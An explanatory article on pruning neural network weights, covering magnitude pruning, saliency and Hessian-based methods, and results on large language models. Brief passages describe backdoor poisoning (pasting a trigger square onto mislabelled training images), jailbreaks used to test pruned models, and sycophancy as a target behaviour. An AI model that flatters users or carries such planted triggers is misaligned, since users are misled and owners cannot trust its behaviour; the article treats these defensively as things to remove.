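# Pruning Neural Network Weights to Remove Learned Behaviour

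## Weights, learned behaviour and what it means to prune

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. Pruning a trained network means setting some of its weights to zero so that they contribute nothing to the output. Most people who prune want a network that is smaller and cheaper to run. In *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021) report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which fill about 350 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits each.

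More recently, researchers have begun to prune networks to remove one particular behaviour, such as reciting a passage from the training data or explaining how to write malware. They still set weights to zero, but they choose them differently. An engineer compressing a network removes the weights that matter least to everything it does, aiming to keep its behaviour the same. To remove a behaviour, researchers look for weights that matter a great deal to that behaviour and little to the rest, so the pruned network should differ from the original only on one kind of input. They also prefer to zero very few weights, whereas compression aims to zero as many as possible.

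Targeted pruning aims to find weights whose removal should suppress a target behaviour while disturbing the behaviours worth keeping as little as possible. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) takes this approach, and Orgad, Wei and colleagues set themselves nearly the same task for harmful answers in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026). Magnitude pruning, the oldest common way to compress a network, instead zeroes the smallest weights, regardless of which behaviour they serve.

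### Neurons, layers and weights

A neuron is a small computing unit. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each one by its own weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative results with zero. Most neurons also add a constant, the bias, to the sum. The name comes from biology, though the networks behind today's language models no longer draw on it (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026).

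Neurons come in layers, and each layer feeds the next. If every neuron in a layer reads the same inputs, all the layer's weights fit in a table with one row per neuron and one column per input. Mathematicians call such a table a matrix. Here is a very small one:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Neuron B | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Suppose the three inputs are 2, 1 and 3. Neuron A produces 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9, and neuron B produces −0.4 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.4. Pruning the weight between input 3 and neuron A removes the 0.3 from the first sum, so neuron A produces 0.6, while neuron B still produces 1.4.

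Suppose the network classifies photographs, and input 3 is zero unless a photograph has a small white square in the corner. The pruned weight had no effect on photographs without the square, so removing it changes neuron A's output only when the square is present. Targeted pruning depends on some weights being at least roughly like this.

In real networks, one weight usually takes part in many computations, and Orgad and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour and a useful one may rely on some of the same weights. Researchers therefore also collect preservation data, examples of what the network should still do after pruning, and use them to identify weights that should not be pruned. Real networks can also be too large for anyone to inspect each weight. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters, a term that covers both weights and biases.

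### How training sets the weights

Training finds these values using a measure of error called the loss. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, about 0.69 if it was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The average loss over many examples measures how badly the network predicts.

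The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. With a slope of 0.2, adding 0.01 to the weight would raise the loss by about 0.002, so the training program lowers the weight a little. It adjusts all the other weights in the same way, then repeats the process with another batch of examples. However, a slope is only reliable for small changes, and pruning can be a large one because it sets a weight to zero. Any method that uses gradients to predict the effect of pruning can therefore be inaccurate.

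Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and gains most of its general knowledge. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specialised collection. Developers use it, for example, to make a model follow instructions or decline dangerous requests. The weight change is a weight's value after fine-tuning minus its value before, and it offers one clue to where a recently learned behaviour might lie.

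### What counts as a learned behaviour

In this literature, a learned behaviour is a tendency, picked up in training, to produce certain outputs for certain inputs. A behaviour such as flattering people isn't written in a line of the network that researchers can read, so they have to identify it from those inputs and outputs. To define one, a researcher needs a set of inputs and a rule for deciding whether an output counts as an instance of the behaviour.

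To test for memorized text, researchers give the model the opening of a passage and check whether it continues word for word. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user too readily, is much harder to test for. Jurafsky and Martin suggest counting how often a model affirms what the user has done, but note that deciding whether a reply is affirming takes judgement. Researchers therefore ask human raters or, more cheaply, a second language model to decide. Orgad and colleagues grade harmful answers with StrongREJECT, an automatic scorer that marks each reply from 0 to 1 and gives a low mark to a reply that agrees to help but contains nothing usable. A different test would pick out a somewhat different behaviour, and perhaps different weights.

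A definition of this kind covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. This limit can be serious for backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of an attacker who tampers with a model so that a square of white pixels makes it assign whatever label the attacker wants. One way to do this is to paste the square onto some of the training pictures and give them all the same false label. The attacker picks a trigger that rarely appears in normal use, so the model does well on ordinary tests and its owner has no reason to suspect anything.

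Outputs also don't show why a model behaves as it does. A model that gives no instructions for writing malware may lack the information, or it may have the information and refuse. A simple test can't distinguish the two, but the difference affects how far the model can be trusted, since a cleverly worded request can sometimes get past a refusal. The same ambiguity applies to unlearning, which in work on language models usually means changing a trained model so that it no longer has particular knowledge or abilities. NIST instead defines machine unlearning as the selective removal of the influence of specific training data. A developer could achieve that by retraining from scratch without the data, but this is very expensive, and pruning is one of several cheaper substitutes. A test of outputs can support the claim that a model has forgotten something only indirectly, because the claim is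 about the inside of the network. Jurafsky and Martin advise readers to treat words like "learn" and "forget" as convenient shorthand.

Pruning provides one kind of evidence that observing outputs cannot. If a researcher sets a few weights to zero and the behaviour fades, then the behaviour depended on those weights in the original network. This does not show that the weights contain the behaviour. Orgad and colleagues describe the weights they look for as necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers, because writing any answer also requires general language abilities.

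### Pruning and its neighbours

Researchers can prune single weights or whole groups of them. In the small table above, zeroing one cell removes one connection, while zeroing a row and the neuron's bias stops that neuron from passing anything to the next layer. Image networks have filters, small grids of weights that slide across a picture to detect a pattern. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, have attention heads, which control how much each word's processing draws on the other words in the text. Researchers can also prune whole filters and heads.

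For compression, the choice between pruning single weights and pruning larger structures depends largely on hardware. Hoefler and colleagues explain that removing whole neurons, filters or heads leaves a smaller network of the ordinary kind, which runs efficiently on ordinary chips. If the zeros are scattered, the computer has to store the positions of the surviving weights to benefit from them. Precision matters much more than speed when the goal is to remove a behaviour, and pruning single weights is more precise. A neuron that helps to produce a harmful answer may also help with grammar or arithmetic, and pruning the whole neuron removes all of its functions. But there are far fewer neurons than weights, so a search over neurons is easier and its results are easier to interpret.

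Fine-tuning, the more familiar tool, can also suppress a behaviour. It uses new examples and can adjust every weight up or down, whereas pruning can only set chosen weights to zero. Pruning therefore cannot teach the network a better response, and whatever the model does instead has to come from the remaining weights. Engineers who prune a network to compress it usually fine-tune it afterwards to recover lost accuracy. Fine-tuning is riskier after pruning to remove a behaviour, because the training that repairs other abilities might also restore the unwanted one.

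Another approach leaves the weights alone and changes the activations, the numbers that neurons produce while they process a particular input. Even a prompt does this in a sense, since Jurafsky and Martin note that whatever a model picks up from a conversation is held in the context and the activations, and is gone when the conversation ends. Researchers can also block or add to certain activations directly as the model runs. As Orgad and colleagues observe, researchers then have to decide where in the text to intervene and what value to put there. A pruned weight stays at zero whatever the input. If a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, the pruning is included in them, whereas users can leave out a run-time intervention by not running its code. To undo the pruning, they would have to restore the missing weights or train the model again.

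### Judging a removal

Most studies of targeted pruning report how much it reduces the unwanted behaviour and how much it damages the rest of the model. The more careful ones also test whether the behaviour comes back.

For backdoors, the standard measure of the drop is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. If an attacker wants every picture with a white square labelled "truck", and the model labels 970 of 1,000 such pictures that way, the rate is 97%. The tester should leave out pictures of trucks, since a clean model would also label those "truck". For other behaviours, researchers use the equivalent rate or an average score, under whatever rule they have chosen. They also need test inputs that were not used to guide the pruning, because a drop on the examples that were used might mean only that the pruning fitted those examples.

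A drop in malware output proves little by itself, because a network with all its weights set to zero would produce no malware either. So researchers also measure other abilities, most often by benchmark accuracy, the percentage of correct answers on a standard set of questions. MMLU, a common choice, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Blind guessing scores about 25%, so a model that falls to that level has in effect lost the ability to answer them.

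Perplexity is a more general measure of how well a language model predicts text. It is the Nth root of the inverse of the probability that the model assigns to a whole test passage, where N is the number of words. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, gives the example of a language with three words: red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text, as if it were choosing blindly among three options at every step. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue". If pruning raises the perplexity on ordinary text, it has made the model worse at predicting language in general.

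Perplexity and benchmark scores can both miss damage from pruning. A model with better perplexity may not do better on a real task, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a broader "evaluation gap", in which test results often overstate how useful a system will be in practice. Damage from pruning is most likely to go unnoticed when it affects behaviour similar to the behaviour being removed. For example, a model pruned to be less sycophantic might keep all its exam scores but start to ignore users who correct it with good reason. A broad benchmark would reveal this only if it included such conversations.

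Zeroing more weights usually reduces the target behaviour further but also does more damage to the model's other abilities. Separability is the extent to which pruning can reduce one behaviour without harming others. Orgad and colleagues argue that it cannot be measured from a single pruned model, so they prune by several amounts and plot the loss of useful ability against the fall in harmfulness. If the behaviour is separable, harmfulness drops steeply while the model stays useful, but if it is entangled with other abilities, harmfulness and usefulness fall together.

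Checking whether the behaviour can return takes more effort. Testers rephrase the request or use a jailbreak, an input designed to get around a model's refusals. They may also fine-tune the pruned model on a few examples of the behaviour and see how quickly it recovers. Some recovery is expected, because training can teach a capable model many things it never did before. Testers therefore learn the most by comparing the pruned model with a similar one that never had the behaviour. If the pruned model learns it from far fewer examples, much of what supported the behaviour probably survived pruning.

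## How magnitude pruning works

Magnitude pruning uses only the weights' absolute values, so it doesn't require running the network or looking at any data. Targeted pruning follows much the same procedure but replaces the absolute value with another importance score, an estimate of how much removing each weight would matter.

### The algorithm

1. Choose the sparsity, the fraction of weights to set to zero.
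2. Take the absolute value of every weight and rank the weights from smallest to largest.
3. Set a threshold *t* so that the chosen fraction of weights has a magnitude of *t* or less.
4. Build a mask, an array of ones and zeros with the same shape as the weights, with a one for every weight to keep.
5. Multiply each weight by its entry in the mask.
6. If accuracy has fallen too far, retrain the surviving weights while holding the others at zero.

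Write wᵢⱼ for the weight that connects input j to output i. Its entry in the mask is

mᵢⱼ = 1 if |wᵢⱼ| > t, and mᵢⱼ = 0 if |wᵢⱼ| ≤ t,

and the pruned weight is mᵢⱼ × wᵢⱼ. Statisticians would call t a quantile of the absolute values, which is how *Confident magnitude-based neural network pruning* (2024) defines it. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, write the whole pruned network as f(x; M ⊙ W′), where x is the input, M is the mask and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The prime on W′ allows for retraining, which changes the surviving weights.

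Here is a layer with six weights:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| Output 2 | −0.60 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

If all three inputs are 1, the outputs are 1.05 and −0.52. Pruning to 50% sparsity removes three of the six weights. Their magnitudes in order are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.80, so weights at or below a threshold of 0.10 are set to zero, and the mask has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). The outputs change only slightly, to 1.10 and −0.60. Zeroing the three largest weights instead gives outputs of −0.05 and 0.08, which are close to zero and have the opposite signs from the originals. The example favours magnitude pruning because the three inputs are the same size.

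### Which weights compete with each other

A global threshold ranks all the weights in the network together, while a per-layer threshold removes the same fraction from every layer. Suppose a network has a second layer with the same six weights, each a hundred times smaller. At 50% sparsity, a global threshold removes all six weights of the second layer and none of the first, so no signal gets through. A per-layer threshold removes three weights from each layer.

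Pruning every layer at the same rate also has a drawback when layers differ greatly in size. In the image network VGG-19, one of the early layers has 1,728 weights and the last convolutional layer has 2.35 million. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that global pruning could shrink this network further than per-layer pruning. They conjecture that equal rates turn the small layers into bottlenecks. In their review of 81 pruning papers, Blalock and colleagues found that pruning every layer equally tends to do worse than pruning globally or choosing a rate for each layer.

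A per-output threshold ranks only the weights that feed the same neuron, so every neuron loses the same fraction of its inputs. Nvidia's sparse tensor cores can skip zeros only if at most two of every four consecutive weights are nonzero. Magnitude pruning can produce this pattern by keeping the two largest weights in each group of four. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times for the matrix multiplications in one language model, and 1.24 times for another model end to end.

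A program that prunes whole neurons or filters gives each group of weights one score, commonly the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values in the group. In the six-weight layer, the first row scores 1.15 and the second 0.72, so the program would remove the second neuron. This removes the weight −0.60 but keeps −0.05, which pruning single weights by magnitude would not do at the same sparsity.

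### Pruning in rounds and retraining

One-shot pruning removes all the chosen weights at once. Iterative pruning removes some of them, retrains the network, ranks the remaining weights again and repeats. A weight that grows during retraining can therefore be kept in the next round. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, the share left after n rounds is 0.8ⁿ, which is 51.2% after three rounds and 10.7% after ten. Iterative pruning usually gives a smaller network than one-shot pruning at the same accuracy, but each round requires more training.

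A weight pruned in an early round normally stays at zero, even if later removals would have made it useful. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a 2016 study that raised this problem. The study's method, which can restore pruned connections, reduced the number of weights in the image network AlexNet by a factor of more than 17.

Retraining methods differ mainly in where the weights start and in the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves them. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on. Fine-tuning, the standard method, continues from the final weights at a small, fixed learning rate. Weight rewinding resets the surviving weights to their values from earlier in training, then repeats the rest of the training with its original learning rates. Learning-rate rewinding also repeats those larger learning rates but starts from the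 final weights.

Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, tested all three methods on image classifiers and a translation network. Weight rewinding gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning, and learning-rate rewinding did as well as weight rewinding or better. They then proposed repeatedly removing the smallest 20% of the remaining weights across the whole network and retraining with learning-rate rewinding for as long as the original training took. On ResNet-50, an image network with 25.5 million parameters, eight rounds of this reduced the number of weights by a factor of 5.96 with no loss of accuracy, and required eight more full training runs.

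### From the 1980s to the lottery ticket hypothesis

Blalock and colleagues trace magnitude pruning to a 1989 paper by Janowsky. According to *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network* (2017), Mozer and Smolensky observed, also in 1989, that training concentrates most of a task in a few of a network's units, so a researcher can remove many of the others.

Other researchers soon questioned whether weights should be removed based on their size. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla tried to move beyond the approximation that "magnitude equals saliency" by using second derivatives to estimate how much removing each weight would increase the loss. A few years later, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork called the magnitude rule plausible but warned that it often eliminates the wrong weights. Interest in neural networks then waned for nearly two decades.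 Hoefler and colleagues date the revival to around 2012, when neural networks began to do well at image recognition, and say researchers have invented nearly every basic approach to pruning at least twice.

Magnitude pruning was one of the reinventions. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, wanted image networks to run on phones, where fetching weights from memory uses far more energy than the arithmetic does. They trained a network, removed the weights below a threshold and retrained the rest. The threshold for each layer was a multiple of the standard deviation of its weights, and they chose the multiples after testing how much accuracy fell when they pruned that layer alone. These were the main results:

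| Network | Weights before | Weights after | Top-5 error before | Top-5 error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61 million | 6.7 million | 19.73% | 19.67% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 10.3 million | 11.32% | 10.88% |

Top-5 error is the share of pictures whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. Pruning affected the layers very unevenly, leaving 84% of the weights in AlexNet's first layer, which takes the picture as input, but only 9% in each of its two largest layers.

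Retraining accounted for much of this success. Without it, Han and colleagues could remove about half of AlexNet's weights before accuracy suffered. One round of pruning and retraining let them cut the number of weights by a factor of five, and several rounds by a factor of nine. However, retraining the pruned AlexNet took 173 hours, while training the original took 75. Removing weights at random, with smaller weights more likely to be removed, gave worse results than removing every weight below a cut-off.

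If a tenth of the weights is enough, training only those weights from the start would take less computation. Researchers who had tried this usually got lower accuracy. Frankle and Carbin found that it could work if the small network started with the right values. They trained a network, pruned its smallest weights, reset every surviving weight to the random value it had before training, and trained the small network alone. They call the small network a winning ticket if it then matches the original. Their lottery ticket hypothesis is that a randomly initialized network contains such a subnetwork, which can reach the same test accuracy as the full network in at most as many training steps.

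Frankle and Carbin's first experiments used a network of 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. With 21.1% of its weights, the pruned network reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the original. With 3.6%, it did about as well as the original. As a control, they kept the same connections but gave the surviving weights new random starting values. Accuracy fell below the original's when 21.1% of the weights remained, whereas the winning tickets, which kept their original starting values, matched the original's accuracy until about 2.9% remained. The pattern of connections alone therefore could not explain the result.

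This early evidence came from small image datasets. In two deeper networks, researchers found winning tickets only when they began training with a low learning rate and raised it gradually. Later experiments on the much larger ImageNet dataset often failed when researchers reset the weights to their initial values, but worked when they reset them to values from early in training, a method that became known as weight rewinding.

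By 2020 there was good evidence that magnitude pruning could compress networks substantially without reducing accuracy, but it was much harder to say how it compared with the alternatives. A quarter of the papers that Blalock and colleagues reviewed did not compare their method with any other pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one. Switching to a better network design generally helped more than pruning.

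### Large language models

Retraining a model with billions of weights takes a lot of computation, so researchers looked for ways to prune language models without retraining them. Plain magnitude pruning does badly when the model isn't retrained. Sun and colleagues compared it with SparseGPT and their own method, Wanda. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the ones it removes. Wanda leaves the remaining weights unchanged, but ranks each weight by its magnitude multiplied by the typical size of the input it receives. Both methods use 128 passages of ordinary text to make their estimates.

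"A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models" reports the effects of pruning half the weights in the main layers of LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-weight model Meta released in 2023. Magnitude pruning raised the model's perplexity from 5.68 to 17.29, compared with 7.22 for SparseGPT and 7.26 for Wanda. Average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning and to 54.2% with Wanda. Blind guessing would score about 36%, so magnitude pruning removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing. The 65-billion-weight model in the same family lost less accuracy, falling from 67.0% to 62.7%.

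Magnitude pruning damaged other model families at much lower sparsity. Removing 10% of the weights from OPT-13B raised its perplexity from 10.13 to 14.45, and removing 20% raised it to about 9,000. Pythia-12B's perplexity rose from 8.59 to 128 at 10% sparsity and to about 200,000 at 20%. Wanda left the perplexity of both models almost unchanged at 20%. Magnitude pruning is therefore a poor baseline for targeted pruning on these models.

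The 17.29 for LLaMA-7B came from per-layer thresholds. Per-output thresholds lowered it to 13.41, and per-input thresholds, which rank only weights applied to the same input, lowered it to 8.86. In the six-weight example, a per-input threshold at 50% sparsity removes the smaller weight in each column, including the −0.60, and moves the second output from −0.52 to 0.10. That looks like a poor choice when all the inputs are equal, but in a language model some inputs are far larger than others, and ranking within one input cancels out the difference. In image classifiers, Sun and colleagues found that per-layer thresholds did slightly better than per-output ones.

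Fine-tuning helped but did not close the gap. With a budget of one day, the magnitude-pruned LLaMA-7B reached a perplexity of 12.43 and the Wanda-pruned one reached 6.28.

### Compression in late 2026

More recent methods can remove a larger share of the weights, mostly by training the model while they prune it. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced ETAPS and compared it with five other methods. Two of the five, ALPS and ELSA, also came after SparseGPT and Wanda. ALPS solves for the mask and the surviving weights one layer at a time, while ELSA optimizes both across the whole model. The table gives the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B on a standard set of Wikipedia text, on which the unpruned model scores 5.47.

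| Method | 50% sparsity | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 16.00 | 1,920 | 50,000 | 110,000 | 48,000 |
| Wanda | 6.92 | 10.79 | 77.08 | 2,226 | 6,477 |
| SparseGPT | 7.00 | 10.20 | 27.77 | 119.4 | 1,369 |
| ALPS | 6.85 | 9.28 | 18.88 | 48.20 | 232.2 |
| ELSA | 7.27 | 8.36 | 12.42 | 17.99 | 27.98 |
| ETAPS | 6.66 | 7.69 | 10.99 | 14.17 | 20.98 |

ETAPS and ELSA had a large advantage in data because they trained on about 67 million tokens, while the first four methods did no such training. They also took longer to run. At 90% sparsity, magnitude pruning took less than a minute on one Nvidia H200 chip, while ETAPS took about 1.7 hours.

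For sparsities above 60%, ETAPS prunes in 32 stages. After stage i, the sparsity is S × (1 − (1 − i/32)³), where S is the final target. If the target is 90%, the model is 79% sparse halfway through the stages, and the later cuts are small. Between cuts, ETAPS trains at most 80 million of the model's 6.5 billion prunable weights. It ranks all the weights together, by magnitude multiplied by the average size of the gradient.

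Much of magnitude pruning's poor performance in the table seems to come from making the whole cut at once and leaving the damage unrepaired. Randrianantenaina and colleagues ran ETAPS with the gradient left out of the score, so that it chose weights by magnitude alone but still pruned in stages and trained in between. Perplexity was 6.71 at 50% sparsity, almost the same as with the full score, and 32.64 at 90%, compared with 48,000 for ordinary magnitude pruning. The training mattered more than the stages. With the full score at 90% sparsity, a single cut followed by training gave a perplexity of 34.17, while 32 stages without training gave 463. Magnitude alone was still a weaker score than the full one, and the gap widened as more weights were removed.

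Even the best of these results show a real loss of ability. ETAPS reduced LLaMA-2-7B's score on the seven tasks from 60.2% to 49.2% at 70% sparsity and to 38.8% at 90%, barely above guessing. The larger LLaMA-2-13B lost less at 70% sparsity, falling from 63.4% to 56.3%, but dropped to 41.9% at 90%. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and Randrianantenaina and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They did not test whether the pruned models still refused dangerous requests.

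## Why large weights usually matter more, and when they do not

Magnitude pruning only works if small weights matter less than large ones. In image networks, this is true often enough that engineers can remove most of the weights and repair the damage by retraining. In OPT-13B and Pythia-12B, removing the smallest fifth of the weights ruined both models. People often justify magnitude pruning by saying that the largest weights carry most of a network's information, but whether this is true depends on what "information" means.

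In the simplest sense, a weight carries information if zeroing it changes the output of its own layer. A more useful measure is the effect on the loss. *Exploring Weight Importance and Hessian Bias in Model Pruning* (Li, Sattar and colleagues, 2020) defines the natural importance of a set of weights as the loss after removing them minus the loss before. This measure is exact but takes a great deal of computation. Scoring each weight individually in a seven-billion-weight model would take seven billion tests, and scoring every set of weights would take vastly more. Magnitude serves as a substitute because it takes far less computation.

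### The effect on a layer's output

A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Zeroing the weight wⱼ on input xⱼ changes the sum by |wⱼxⱼ|. If all the inputs have the same magnitude, zeroing the weight with the smallest magnitude changes the sum least.

The same reasoning extends to many weights and many examples. Suppose the inputs vary independently around zero and have the same average square, s. If we zero a set of a neuron's weights, the average squared change in its output is s times the sum of the squares of those weights. For a given number of weights, removing those smallest in magnitude therefore minimises this change. The six-weight layer from the previous section has the rows (0.80, −0.05, 0.30) and (−0.60, 0.10, −0.02). Its three smallest weights account for only 1.2% of the sum of squares, so in this sense the three largest carry nearly all of the layer's signal.

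This argument holds only if the inputs are similar in size and do not rise and fall together. It also applies only to the layer's output, and later layers may amplify a small change there or cancel a large one.

### The effect on the loss

Le Cun and colleagues define the saliency of a weight as the change in the loss caused by deleting it. To avoid testing every weight, they estimate the change from the shape of the loss around the trained network. If one weight changes by a small amount d, the loss changes by about

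gd + hd²/2,

where g is the gradient, the slope of the loss for that weight, and h is the curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes as the weight moves. Pruning changes the weight from w to zero, so d = −w and the loss changes by about

−gw + hw²/2.

If training has reached a minimum, the slope is zero and only hw²/2 remains. If every weight also has the same curvature, ranking the weights by hw²/2 gives the same order as ranking them by magnitude.

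Curvature can easily reverse the order. A weight of 0.2 with a curvature of 4 has a saliency of 0.08, while a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.2 has a saliency of 0.025. Magnitude pruning would remove the smaller weight first, even though its saliency is more than three times as high.

Optimal Brain Damage, the method of Le Cun and colleagues, ranks weights by hw²/2, where w is the weight and h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to it. This ignores interactions between weights. The full matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 6.5 million for their network of roughly 2,600 weights. They used only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight and takes about as much work to compute as the gradient. The method also assumes that training has converged, which makes the gradient negligible. Developers often stop training a large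 language model before it reaches a minimum, so this assumption may not hold. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) gives the general formula, which includes the gradient term.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network that read handwritten digits from postal codes. Deleting weights by saliency raised the loss much less than deleting them by magnitude, and random deletion raised it too much to plot on the same chart. The predicted loss agreed well with the measured loss for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. Beyond that, the predictions became less accurate because the method ignores interactions between weights and treats the loss as quadratic. With retraining, the network performed almost the same after about 60% of its weights were deleted.

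How much a weight matters also depends on the choice of loss. Guided by the saliencies, Le Cun and colleagues removed the entire second-to-last layer of an earlier network with 10,000 parameters. The mean squared error on the training digits rose tenfold, but the network misclassified fewer of the test digits.

Curvature also helps determine how many bits of information a weight carries. Suppose an engineer rounds a weight and accepts a rise of ε in the loss. The rounded value can then be off by √(2ε/h), so a weight with high curvature needs more digits. Storing its magnitude takes roughly ½ log₂(hw²/2ε) bits, which again depends on the saliency, hw²/2. A weight whose saliency equals ε needs no bits, and each fourfold increase in saliency adds one. By this measure too, a larger weight carries more information only if the curvatures are similar.

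### Weights that can replace each other

In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork found that interactions between weights were strong in every problem they examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the whole Hessian, H. When it removes a weight, it also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the loss as far as possible. The estimated cost of removing weight q is

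w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq),

where [H⁻¹]_qq is the diagonal entry for that weight in the inverse of the Hessian.

Suppose a neuron has three weights, A, B and C, each with a curvature of 1. The inputs to A and B nearly always rise and fall together, so the Hessian entry for that pair is 0.9. C does not interact with either.

| Weight | Value | Optimal Brain Damage score | Optimal Brain Surgeon score |
|---|---|---|---|
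| A | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.024 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.080 | 0.015 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage would both remove C first. Optimal Brain Surgeon would remove B and raise A from 0.5 to 0.86, which compensates for nearly all of B's effect. By its measure, removing C, the smallest weight, would raise the loss more than removing either A or B alone. However, removing both A and B would raise the loss by 0.385, almost ten times the sum of their separate scores.

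Hassibi and Stork demonstrated the problem on a nine-weight network trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In one trained network, magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage each deleted a different weight that the network needed, and retraining could not repair the damage. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a third weight and adjusted the others, leaving zero error without retraining. When they trained the network from other starting points, the two simpler methods sometimes deleted a suitable weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon always did.

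The full Hessian is too large to use for a model with seven billion weights, since it would have about 49 billion billion entries, and Hoefler and colleagues note that it may not have an inverse. Later methods therefore work on one layer at a time and aim to preserve that layer's output instead of the final loss. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) explains that the Hessian for this smaller problem depends only on the average products of pairs of inputs to the layer. The output argument is thus a special case of the loss argument, in which the loss is the squared error in one layer's output.

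### How weight decay helps

Magnitude pruning would probably work less well without weight decay, a common part of training that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. One way to do this is to add λw²/2 to the loss for each weight, where λ is a small constant. Training then tends to keep a weight large only if it reduces the prediction error enough to offset the penalty.

Suppose the task alone would set a weight to w*, and the loss rises around that value with curvature h. With weight decay, the weight settles at

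w = w* × h/(h + λ).

If w* is 1 and λ is 0.1, the weight settles at 0.91 when the curvature is 1, at 0.5 when it is 0.1, and at 0.09 when it is 0.01. A weight with no effect on the task goes to zero. Decay therefore has the largest effect on weights that the task barely constrains, so magnitude also reflects curvature.

Weight decay also changes how much the task loss rises when a weight is removed. Training now stops where the slope of the task loss, g, balances the pull of decay, so g = −λw. Putting this into the earlier formula gives an increase of (λ + h/2)w². For weights whose curvature h is small compared with λ, the multiplier λ + h/2 is nearly the same, so ranking them by magnitude is almost the same as ranking them by the increase in loss.

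Developers usually choose a small λ, so weight decay works slowly. Saleem, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) used 0.0001 to train the image network ResNet-20 in *Insights into the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Iterative Magnitude Pruning*. With their learning rates and 160 passes through the data, a weight that the task never pushed in either direction would shrink to about 4% of its starting size. Idle weights become small, but they rarely reach exactly zero.

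Le Cun and colleagues noted that deleting the smallest weights, retraining and repeating in ever finer steps approaches a form of weight decay that shrinks small weights disproportionately fast. But ordinary decay leaves many unnecessary weights in place. Other researchers had used weight decay to train networks on three logic puzzles. Hassibi and Stork's method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, matched the accuracy of these networks with 14 weights instead of 58, 15 instead of 39, and 4 instead of 39.

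### When one input is much larger

Now suppose the inputs to the six-weight layer are 1, 100 and 1. Each cell below shows a weight multiplied by its input.

| | From input 1 | From input 2 | From input 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.80 | −5.00 | 0.30 | −3.90 |
| Output 2 | −0.60 | 10.00 | −0.02 | 9.38 |

The weight −0.05, the second smallest in the layer, now contributes far more to the first output than the other two weights together. Magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity still removes −0.02, −0.05 and 0.10, which flips the signs of both outputs, from −3.90 and 9.38 to 1.10 and −0.60.

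Wanda avoids this. Sun and colleagues define its score as

Sᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼ| × ‖xⱼ‖₂,

where ‖xⱼ‖₂ is the norm of input j, the square root of the sum of its squares over all the tokens in a sample of text. With only the one example above, the norms are 1, 100 and 1, so the scores are the sizes of the numbers in the table. Removing the three lowest-scoring weights gives −4.20 and 10.00, close to the original outputs. Wanda normally ranks the weights within each output separately, but this small layer shows why the input belongs in the score.

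An input of 100 is plausible. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work that found that, in language models with about six billion parameters or more, a few internal features are about 100 times larger than the rest. Zeroing those features severely damages the model's predictions.

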